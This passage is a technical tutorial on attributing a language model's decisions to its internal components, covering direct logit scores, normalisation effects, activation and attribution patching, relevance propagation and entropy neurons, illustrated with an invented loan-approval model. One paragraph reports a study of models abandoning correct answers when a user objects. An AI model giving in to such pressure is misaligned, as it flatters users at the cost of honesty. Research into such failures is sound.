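$$a_{\text{head}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_j \alpha_j\, (w_j \cdot u)$$

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split, without the normalisation, to total the contributions of two spans of the prompt to a token's logit. An auditor could compare the contributions of the applicant's name and the repayment record in the same way. The name's total may also include other information that earlier heads moved to its position.

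Attention weights alone can be misleading about how much a head contributes to an answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) illustrate this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its output has almost no overlap with the direction for "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki".

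They tested the idea on models that had to find a fact in a long text and infer the answer from it. In Qwen3-8B, they picked 50 heads by direct contribution and disabled them by replacing the vector that steers each head's attention with an average one. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads picked by the best attention-based method lowered it only to 0.292. Their score is also contrastive, but in a different sense from the margin. It uses only the target's logit and compares what a head contributes from the relevant passage with what it contributes from the rest of the text.

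Researchers often use direct scores to decide which components to study more closely. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies them to a logit difference in 50 small transformers that predict the rank of elliptic curves. The second-layer MLP contributed 3.2 times as much as the first-layer MLP and 7.5 times as much as a typical head, so the study then examined that MLP's neurons.

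Scores for the target alone are harder to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. On the prompts with the strongest pull toward the word, the MLP in layer 27 added 12.4 to its logit when the model broke the instruction and 9.7 when it obeyed, while attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Some of the 12.4 may be an increase that other words also received, and a margin would remove that part.

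### What freezing the scale leaves out

Direct scores hold $s$ fixed, but $s$ depends on the whole stream. A component's exact direct effect is the change in the margin when the auditor subtracts the component's output from the final stream and repeats the normalisation, keeping the outputs of all later components fixed.

In this invented example, the two disagree. The stream has four dimensions, so $s$ is half the stream vector's length, and the last two entries are always zero. The direction $u$ is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the first entry of each component's output is how far it pushes toward "approve" over "deny".

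| Component | Output (first two entries) | Direct score | Margin without it | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4, 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Name | −2, 0 | −0.40 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Echo | 3, 4 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Filler | 1, 3 | 0.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 6, 8 | 1.20 | | about 0.2 |

The echo component's output (3, 4) points the same way as the total (6, 8), so it only lengthens the stream, and normalisation undoes that. It gets half the credit for the margin, but removing it leaves the margin unchanged. The filler component has a positive direct score, but removing it raises the margin, because its output mostly lengthens the stream and so shrinks the other components' contributions after normalisation. Removing the name component raises the margin by exactly as much, although its direct score is negative.

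If $s'$ is the scale after the removal, the gap between the two measures is:

$$\text{exact effect} - a_c = \Big(\sum_{k \neq c} h_k \cdot u\Big)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

An auditor can compute each component's exact effect from the saved vectors without rerunning the model. But the exact effects don't add up to the margin. In the table they sum to about 0.2 instead of 1.2, so they aren't shares of the decision.

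In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct scores with exact effects for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens. The direct scores were off by 49% of the exact effect's average size, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Even a 30% error is too large to ignore when two components have similar scores.

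The 49% is for the logit of the correct token, not for a margin. By the formula above, the error grows with the total contribution of all the other components, which can be large for a single logit. GPT-2's raw logits are large in magnitude, so a 1% change in the scale can move one by about 1, but it moves a margin of 2 by only 0.02. The error is therefore probably smaller for a margin, although Baroni and colleagues did not measure it.

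Model size may matter too. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so each can be a sizeable part of the stream. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing one component's output with its output on another prompt barely changed the final scale. They warned that zeroing a component in the last few layers could change it more, because those layers supply most of the stream's length. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, zeroing a head with a positive direct effect could increase the margin, and only a change in the LayerNorm scale could have caused this.

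Baroni and colleagues also built models without this problem. They replaced the scale in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adjust. This took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Direct scores had an error of 0% in the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, because the divisor is constant. A copy trained for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place had an error of 58%, so the extra training did not cause the improvement.

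The modified models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Their loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher on a filtered version of the Pile, a broad collection of text, and slightly lower on the kind of web text used for the extra training. But they were more confident than the originals, partly because neurons that act through the normalisation had stopped working. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output, for example, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. An auditor could score a modified model exactly, but it would be a slightly different model from the one making the loan decisions. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using a modified model as a stand-in for the original, and they tested only the GPT-2 family.

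A different remedy keeps the model and changes the direction. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, studied VideoMamba, a video classifier that isn't a transformer but also adds the outputs of its blocks to a residual stream and normalises the result. The natural readout direction is the classifier's weight vector $w$ for the predicted class, which plays the role of an unembedding vector. They point out that this gives credit to parts of the video that only rescale the stream, as the echo component does, and therefore have no effect on the logit. The direction to which the logit actually responds is its gradient:

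$$\nabla = \frac{1}{s}\big(w - (w \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the stream scaled to length 1. The formula removes the part of $w$ that points along the stream, and in their model this part was 32–44% as long as $w$.

For a margin, $u$ replaces $w$, and the part to remove has length $|m|/\sqrt{D}$, where $m$ is the margin and $D$ the number of dimensions. This length approaches zero as the two answers approach a tie. Rescaling alone therefore adds little to ordinary direct scores in close decisions, where a small bias can change the outcome.

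A single gradient is exact only for tiny changes, and a typical VideoMamba block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient along the path from the stream before each block to the stream after it. The resulting scores add up almost perfectly to the total change in the logit. They also identified important parts of the video somewhat better than the classifier's weight vector did. In tests that hid and revealed regions in order of importance, the averaged gradient had a faithfulness score of 0.452 against the weight vector's 0.414 on one dataset, and 0.390 against 0.373 on another. It had no advantage for ranking whole frames on the second dataset.

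### Contributions that later layers change

Even the exact direct effect covers only the direct path from a component to the output. Later components read the stream, so a change in one component's output also changes theirs. Gema and colleagues list three sources of error in direct scores. The first is the normalisation, which they treat as mild because it rescales all heads by about the same factor at any one step. The division by $s$ does affect all heads about equally, but components differ in how much they change $s$, as the filler component example showed.

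Later attention heads are another source of error. A later head can amplify or cancel an earlier head's contribution, which makes the direct score too small, too large or even the wrong sign. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents cancellation in a four-layer transformer, where certain heads consistently removed the output of earlier ones, apparently to free space in the stream. Suppose that in the loan model an early head adds 2 to the margin and a later head removes it. The scores of +2 and −2 still add up correctly, but an auditor could report one strong component for approval and another for denial when together they have no effect on the decision.

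The third source is later MLP layers, which can turn an output with no bearing on either answer into one that favours a particular answer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* found this in a Gemma model. The direct contribution of the model's late heads to the written sign's lead over the opposite sign was exactly zero. Yet disabling those heads on one set of problems changed the lead, because they acted through the MLP layers that followed.

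A component's direct score can also point toward the wrong answer even when the model needs that component to get the right one. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. Several heads attended to the "32" and raised its logit more than that of any other token. In a comparison between "45" and "32", these heads would get negative direct scores, as if they opposed a valid answer. But they supplied the start year to the last four MLP layers, two of which raised the logits of exactly the years above it. Other sets of components of similar size performed very badly when they shared no heads with the original set.

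The tuned lens corrects part of this. It learns a linear map for each layer that turns the stream at that depth into an estimate of the model's final output, so an early head's score reflects what later layers usually do to its contribution. Gema and colleagues tried it on Gemma-3-27B and found that most of the important heads were still in the later layers, but that direct scores had ranked two heads in layer 11 too low. A linear map can't reproduce what an MLP does, though, so a head that matters only through later MLPs still gets a low score.

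Gema and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another run and measures the change in the margin. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, most of each method's top ten heads were in the upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Patching is not a perfect standard either, because it changes one head at a time and can miss a head's contribution when other heads compensate for the change. They therefore claim only that their top heads matter as a group.

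### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

The 2023 Chinchilla study was an early comparison of direct and total effects in a large model. It examined how the model chose the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from six topics on which it did well. The study measured each component's direct contribution to the correct letter's logit, minus its average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. Components that raise all four logits equally therefore scored zero. Subtracting the average over the full vocabulary instead would have kept them.

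Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of all positive direct effects. Most of these MLP layers contributed strongly only when the correct answer was one or two particular letters, and some lowered the correct answer's score when it was a different letter. An auditor who never swaps the labels could mistake such a layer for one that favours approval.

Lieberum and colleagues then measured each component's total effect by inserting its output from a question with a different correct answer and letting the change affect all later layers. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers suspected that later layers weaken logits that have become too strong, but did not test this. They also considered the frozen scale and side effects of mixing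 two prompts as possible causes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported behaviour that fits the first explanation. Late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely token, and when the researchers disabled one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss.

In contrast, head 18 in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than direct effect. It attended to the text of the correct answer and moved that information to the last position, where later heads used it to find the matching letter. Inserting all 45 components at once recovered most of the model's performance, so the direct scores identified a good set of final steps, even though they ranked the individual components poorly. A head in a lending model could likewise carry information from the applicant's name to later layers, even if its direct score were near zero.

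## Testing contributions by changing the model's internal activity

Direct scores are calculated from a single run, so they can't show what the model would have answered if a component's output had been different. Activation patching tests this by replacing the component's output with its output on another prompt and recomputing all later layers. The Chinchilla study measured total effects this way.

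### Two prompts and a swap

The method needs two prompts that lead to different answers and differ as little as possible. In the loan example, the clean prompt could describe an applicant who has "never" missed a payment, for whom the model replies "approve". The corrupted prompt has "often" instead of "never", and the model replies "deny". The two words should have the same number of tokens, so that positions in the two prompts line up. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own experience, describe a procedure much like this:

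1. Run the model on one prompt (the source) and save every component's output.
2. Run the model on the other prompt (the destination), but overwrite one component's output with the saved one. Later layers compute their outputs from the changed stream.
3. Compare the margin with the margin of the destination run without the patch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component.

When the source is the clean prompt, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the change as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

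$$\text{restored share} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean margin is 3, the corrupted margin is −2, and patching the component raises the margin to 0.5, the patch closes half of the gap.

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the prompts. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can patch from "The Louvre is in" and find the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation would instead find those that handle the language. In the loan example, both prompts contain the instruction that drives the format component. If the component's output is the same in both runs, swapping it has no effect, whichever quantity the auditor measures. If its output is stronger when the repayment record is bad, swapping it does have an effect, and the auditor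 still needs to measure the margin to cancel that effect.

### Restoring a corrupted run or corrupting a clean one

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising copies a component's clean output into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the original answer. Noising copies the component's corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to keep that answer.

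Heimersheim and Nanda use a small invented circuit to show that the two directions can give different results. In a version for the loan decision, component A responds to the applicant's income, B responds to the repayment record, and C combines the two and raises "approve". The corrupted prompt makes both the income and the record bad. In an AND circuit, C needs both A and B, while in an OR circuit, either is enough.

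| Patched component | AND, restoring | AND, corrupting | OR, restoring | OR, corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | breaks the approval | restores the approval | no effect |
| B | no effect | breaks the approval | restores the approval | no effect |
| C | restores the approval | breaks the approval | restores the approval | breaks the approval |

Restoring activations reveals only C in the AND circuit, and corrupting them reveals only C in the OR circuit. An auditor who patched in only one direction could wrongly conclude that income and repayment record play no part in the decision. Real transformers can contain both structures, since a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND and two redundant heads behave like an OR.

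Restoring C recovers the answer in both circuits, even while A and B stay corrupted, because C's clean output already reflects the clean income and repayment signals. So earlier components can still matter when restoring a late one recovers the answer.

Patching one component also doesn't show how its effect reaches the output. If patching component A changes the margin, A may act only through a later component B, or it may act on the output directly while B amplifies or dampens the result. Path patching separates these cases by sending A's changed output to one chosen later component while everything else receives the original. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large pieces of the model, then moving to smaller ones, and using path patching last.

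### The choice of corrupted prompt

Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of corrupted prompt affects patching results, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

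Zhang and Nanda also compared word swaps with adding random noise to the word's embedding, a common way to corrupt a prompt without writing a second one. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After noise, the average weight was 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole margin after a word swap (a restored share of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). They suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommend word swaps where possible.

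Some researchers replace a component's output with zeros. This carries a similar risk, and it also removes everything the component does, including work unrelated to the question.

### Estimating every effect at once

Activation patching takes one extra run per component. Gradients give an estimate for all components together. Let $a_c$ be component $c$'s output in the destination run and $a'_c$ its saved output from the source run. Attribution patching assumes that the margin keeps changing at its initial rate as the first turns into the second:

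$$\hat\Delta_c = (a'_c - a_c)\cdot \nabla_{a_c} m$$

A single backward pass, which works from the margin back toward the input, computes the gradients for all components.

The assumption fails when the margin changes nonlinearly as the patch is applied. Suppose that applying a fraction $t$ of a patch changes the margin by $3t - 1.5t^2$. The full patch changes it by 1.5, but attribution patching uses the initial slope and estimates 3, twice the real effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects for connections between components were also about twice as large as the measured effects (the fitted line had a slope of 0.531), and that the two agreed only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The estimates still worked better than an earlier automated method for finding the parts of a model behind a behaviour.

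*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller remainder. The quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. A Hessian-vector product computes this term without building $H$. In the example, the term is −1.5, which corrects the estimate from 3 to 1.5.

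*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error, so measuring a few effects exactly could correct most of it.

Estimates can also miss important components. *AtP\** (2024) describes two ways this happens. The first occurs when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. A tiny change then barely moves its attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a full swap would redirect the head. *AtP\** therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after them. The second occurs when a component's positive and negative effects through different routes nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide a real effect. *AtP\** prevents this cancellation by dropping parts of the backward pass. It also patches random groups of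 low-ranked components and uses the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Integrated gradients handle the curve by averaging the gradient at $K$ points along the way from one run to the other:

$$\text{IG}_c = (a'_c - a_c)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_c} m(t_k)$$

In the example, the slopes at $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$ are 2.25 and 0.75, and their average is 1.5, the exact effect. If only one component moves along the path, the average approaches the exact effect for any smooth curve as $K$ grows. But moving one component at a time would again take separate runs for each. A common shortcut moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other and scores all components together, so the scores are no longer exact.

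Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the margin itself and divides it among the inputs of each module, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. For transformers, this amounts to gradient × input with a modified backward pass. The relevance of an internal vector $h$ is

$$R_h = \sum_k h_k\, \tilde g_k$$

where $\tilde g$ is the modified gradient. One modification replaces a neuron's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. If an input of 5 produces an output of 1 and the neuron has levelled off, its slope is 0, so an ordinary gradient gives it no credit. The ratio is 0.2, and 0.2 × 5 recovers the whole output. Versions of the method differ in how they treat attention. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, while AttnLRP uses a linear approximation to follow how they respond to the input.

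The table compares the costs for a model with 5,200 components, the number in Chinchilla, counting forward and backward passes alike.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for 5,200 components | Second prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2, plus 1 per component | 0 | 5,202 | yes |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Integrated gradients, $K = 5$ | 2 + $K$ | $K$ | 12 | yes |
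| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

Relevance propagation takes little compute, partly because it needs no second prompt. But it explains the whole margin on one prompt rather than the difference that one change makes, so it does not hold the applicant's other details constant.

### How good the estimates are

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that also takes one forward and one backward pass. It sends the target's unembedding vector back through the model while holding the model's activations fixed. Each backward step is linear in that vector, so starting instead from the target's vector minus the distractor's would give a contrastive score.

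Jantsch and colleagues compared methods for ranking input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They blanked out either the top-ranked tokens or all the others, and recorded the probability of the right answer each time. A good ranking makes the probability fall in the first case but not in the second. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Method | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
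|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient × input barely beat a random ranking on two of the three tasks, and plain attention weights beat integrated gradients on all three. But the test measures only the probability of the right answer, so a method also scores well for finding tokens that raise the probability of both answers an auditor wants to compare.

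For internal components, the main public comparison of methods is a benchmark in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025). In one part, each method must find the small set of components and connections that performs a task, across four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced integrated gradients in the benchmark's baselines with a form of relevance propagation, which worked well for connections between large components as well as for single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the same benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions helped. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, took first place on the leaderboard with its ranking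 of connections. All these results concern sets of components, and a method can find a good set but still misjudge how much each member matters.

The usual compromise is to estimate all the effects and then test the largest with real patches. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* to study why models drop correct answers when a user objects. They used attribution patching to rank neurons and heads in four open models by their estimated effect on the margin of a fixed right answer over a fixed wrong one. They then patched the top-ranked components to check that they were involved. Many of the components involved in giving in to pressure were also involved in accepting good evidence, which helps explain why training a model to resist pressure often made it less able to accept good evidence.

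### What to measure at the output

Patching results also depend on the output quantity. The next table removes the format, credit and name components from the loan example in turn and shows six measures. The last is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution $Q$ over all tokens has moved from the original $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

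| Measure | Full model | Without format | Without credit | Without name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "approve" | 7.75 | 3.75 | 6.75 | 8 |
| Margin over "deny" | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "approve" | −0.22 | −0.77 | −0.99 | −0.14 |
| Probability of "approve" | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Top answer | approve | approve | deny | approve |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

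The format component has no effect on the margin or the top answer, but it affects every other measure. By KL divergence, it matters more than the credit component, even though removing the credit component reverses the decision. KL divergence is reasonable for finding what keeps the model's whole output the same, but it doesn't explain why the model chose approval.

The top answer is too coarse a measure to replace the margin, because it shows no effect for the name component either. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such all-or-nothing measures for confirming a finished explanation, not for searching for one. When many components each contribute a little, accuracy can show no effect for most of them and a full effect for the one that happens to change the answer.

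Changes in probability are hard to compare, because adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Log-probability responds more evenly, but it hardly changes once the answer is close to certain. Both measures also combine two effects, since the probability of "approve" can rise because its own logit went up or because others went down.

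Zhang and Nanda measured how much this choice can matter in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that models recall such facts mainly in MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of patching MLP layers at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. After a word swap, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and only 1.22 by margin. After noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by margin, so by margin the middle tokens had the larger total effect. Support for the proposal therefore ranges from strong to almost none, depending on the measure.

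These figures come from patching five neighbouring layers at a time, which can exaggerate a peak. In the original noise-and-probability setting, the peak effect of patching five layers together was 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Several layers may together do a job that none does alone, so the result applies to the group, not to any one layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the margin and advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the margin most when measures disagree, but they advise computing several because an extra measure takes almost no compute once the model has run.

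### When damage looks like help

The margin can also be misleading, because it can improve when a patch merely disrupts the model. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. Disruption pushes the output toward an even spread over all tokens, which lowers the largest logit the most. The component then looks as if it helped to restore the right answer.

The numbers below are invented. The vocabulary consists of "approve", "deny" and 10,000 other tokens, whose logits stay at 0. All three patches raise the margin from −5 to −1, which is a restored share of 0.4.

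| Run | Logit of "approve" | Logit of "deny" | Margin | P(approve) | P(deny) | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14 | 9 | 5 | 98.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Corrupted prompt | 9 | 14 | −5 | 0.7% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Patch that raises "approve" | 13 | 14 | −1 | 26.7% | 72.7% | 99.4% |
| Patch that lowers "deny" | 9 | 10 | −1 | 20.2% | 54.9% | 75.1% |
| Patch that damages the model | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.27% |

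The damaged model almost never gives either answer, and "approve" is less likely than before the patch. An auditor who saw only the margins would rank the three patches equally.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. Reporting both logits and the total probability of the two answers shows the damage here, since both logits fall and the total probability drops sharply. Because logits have an arbitrary zero point, the auditor should first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary.

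Damage typically lowers the total and pulls the margin toward zero, but a low total alone isn't proof of damage. In the four-token loan example, removing the format component cuts the total from 99% to 56% without changing the margin. When an auditor corrupts a clean run, damage shrinks a positive margin, which makes the component look necessary.

### Backup components and components that oppose the answer

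Some components do little until another is disabled. In GPT-2 Small, disabling a name mover head causes backup heads to copy the name instead. This is an OR circuit, so corrupting one component at a time understates its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues, who found that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a credit component adds 2 to the margin, a backup replaces 1.4 of it and patching shows an effect of only 0.6.

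Most such components remain visible, but a fixed cut-off could exclude them. The direct score from the intact run is still 2, so a component with a large direct score and a small patching effect may have a backup. Later layers that dampen strong signals can produce the same gap. Patching the original component and the suspected backup together distinguishes the two causes, because the effect should return to about 2 if a backup caused the gap.

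Other components push against the answer the model gives. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the right name's logit, and disabling them improves its performance on the name task. Zhang and Nanda found that the margin detected both heads after a word swap, but probability missed one. The right name's average probability in the corrupted run was 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. To count as detected, a head's effect had to be two standard deviations from the average effect. That put the threshold at about −0.027, and the missed head's effect was −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and probability missed both heads.

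An auditor has the same problem with a lending model that is nearly certain to deny an applicant. The probability of "approve" is already close to zero, so it can't fall enough to reveal a component that makes approval even less likely.

Opposing components also make it hard to tell whether an explanation is complete. Suppose four components contribute 2, 1.5, 1 and −1.5 to a margin of 3. The first two give 3.5, or 117% of the margin, even though they leave out the other two. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. The KL divergence penalises overshooting as well as falling short, but it is also affected by changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the decision.

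### Relevance propagation on real mistakes

Mistakes on ordinary tasks rarely come with a matching corrupted prompt, so Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the benchmark failures for which they had chosen target and distractor tokens. They propagated the margin of the wrong token over the right one back to the prompt. Words that favoured the mistake got positive scores, and words that opposed it got negative scores. The prompts averaged 54 tokens on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and 12,374 on GAIA2, the benchmark of long agent tasks.

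When the scores for the prompt were uninformative, the researchers built a graph of how relevance passed between positions from layer to layer. This normally takes a backward pass for each position, but they processed several positions in parallel. Batches of 16 cut the time for a 63-token prompt from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds.

Input scores alone explained 34 of the 57 mistakes analysed on IFEval, EvalPlus (programming) and MATH. In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to the words that should have decided its output, like the ban on commas that Qwen3-0.6B ignored. In another case, a user asked the same model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket, with a margin of 5.25. Words in the prompt strongly supported the bracket. In the graph, this support doubled in layer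 16 and overtook the support for "First", but layers 18, 20 and 23 then added enough for "First" to win.

Tan and colleagues also examined the IFEval mistakes in larger models. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the words of the instruction had clearly negative scores on average, so they now opposed the mistake. Where the larger models still made the same mistake, the scores looked almost the same as in the small model.

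To test the scores, the researchers masked the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with an ordinary gradient. AttnLRP and CP-LRP succeeded in every case, and the gradient in 96.7%. But a case counted as a success even if the right token hadn't become the first choice, so masking that merely disrupted the model could pass the test, much as a damaging patch can improve a margin.

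The choice of distractor mattered moderately. Across three other distractors tried on each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. Deciding whether a set of scores explained a mistake was less reliable. Two annotators at first agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

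On IFEval and GAIA2, few mistakes yielded a usable pair of tokens, mainly because the researchers could not find a distractor (a single token that would put the model back on course) for about two-thirds of all mistakes. There may be no such token when a model misunderstands a task from the start.

MATH had the largest share of mistakes that neither the input scores nor the graphs explained. In one MATH case, the graph attributed the wrong token mostly to the marker that begins every text and to fixed biases inside the model, and almost none of it to the reasoning steps in the prompt. Attention heads often put large weights on that marker regardless of the text, so its score reveals little about where the calculation went wrong.

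## Components that change confidence but not the choice

Patching a component can change the margin between two answers even if the component favours neither of them. A scale component, for example, stretches or shrinks all the logits by the same factor. The margin changes by that factor too, and the ranking of the answers stays the same.

Suppose the loan model has a fifth component, which divides every logit by 1.25.

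| | Logits (approve, deny, refer, the) | P(approve) | P(deny) | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scale component | 7.75, 6.25, 3, 3 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| With the scale component | 6.2, 5, 2.4, 2.4 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.69 |

Scaling down all the logits shrinks the lead of "approve" over "deny", but "approve" remains the top answer. Subtracting the "deny" logit from the "approve" logit cancels a boost that both answers share, but it doesn't cancel this change of scale.

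Components add vectors to the residual stream and cannot scale the logits directly, so this one divides them by lengthening the stream before the final normalisation. Its output is three-quarters as long as the rest of the stream, and at right angles to it and to every unembedding vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the whole stream becomes $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long, so the scale $s$ rises from 1 to 1.25.

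The component's direct score is 0, because its output has no overlap with the direction that separates "approve" from "deny". Its real effect depends on the margin it acts on. If $m'$ and $s'$ are the margin and the scale without the component, then:

$$\text{effect on the margin} = m'\left(\frac{s'}{s} - 1\right)$$

The effect is 1.5 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.3 for this applicant and +0.3 for an applicant with a margin of −1.5. The same component seems to oppose approval in the first case and support it in the second, and an auditor who averages its effect over equal numbers of both kinds of applicant gets zero.

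### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP layer of real models work much like this. Researchers studying GPT-2 noticed a few with long output vectors that barely affected the logits. This was odd because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so an output vector normally stays long only if that improves the model's predictions. Increasing the activation of these neurons changed the entropy of the output more than doing the same to other neurons, so they became known as entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues worked out how they act.

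To find them in GPT-2 Small, they measured how much the effect of each neuron's output vector $w$ varies across the vocabulary:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

A neuron whose effects have low variance across the logits adds about the same amount to each one, and the softmax cancels most of that. Entropy neurons combine this low variance with a long output vector.

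Stolfo and colleagues then used a singular value decomposition to split the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions and measure how strongly each one affects the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the strength drops to almost zero at around the 755th direction, leaving about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector, and the normalisation then shrinks every logit.

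The researchers tested this explanation by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activation and measuring the absolute change in the loss, the negative log-probability of the next token in the text. They let the normalisation scale respond to the change when measuring the total effect, and held it at its original value when measuring what they call the direct effect. A neuron in the last layer has no later components to act through, so any gap between the two effects comes from the scale. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some of them the direct effect was a small fraction of it.

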